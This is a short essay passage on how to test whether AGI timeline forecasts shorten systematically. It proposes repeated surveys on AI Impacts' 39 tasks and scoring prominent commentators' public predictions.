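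AGI is a single event that hasn't happened, so researchers would have to combine forecasts of many smaller events to test whether forecast dates shorten systematically. AI Impacts already asks about 39 specific tasks. If it asked the same people about them every few months, and recorded probabilities for fixed years instead of only median dates, it could test without waiting for AGI whether one revision predicts the next. The tasks would need to be varied, because a better language model might bring thirty of them closer at once, while folding laundry depends on robotics.

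One of jessicata's readers suggested a program to collect and score every testable public claim by about a hundred prominent commentators. That would stop graders from picking only the memorable claims, though it would still miss people who never make predictions in public. If forecasters kept revising their predictions on varied tasks in the same direction, they would have good reason to move their AGI dates further after each surprise than they do now.
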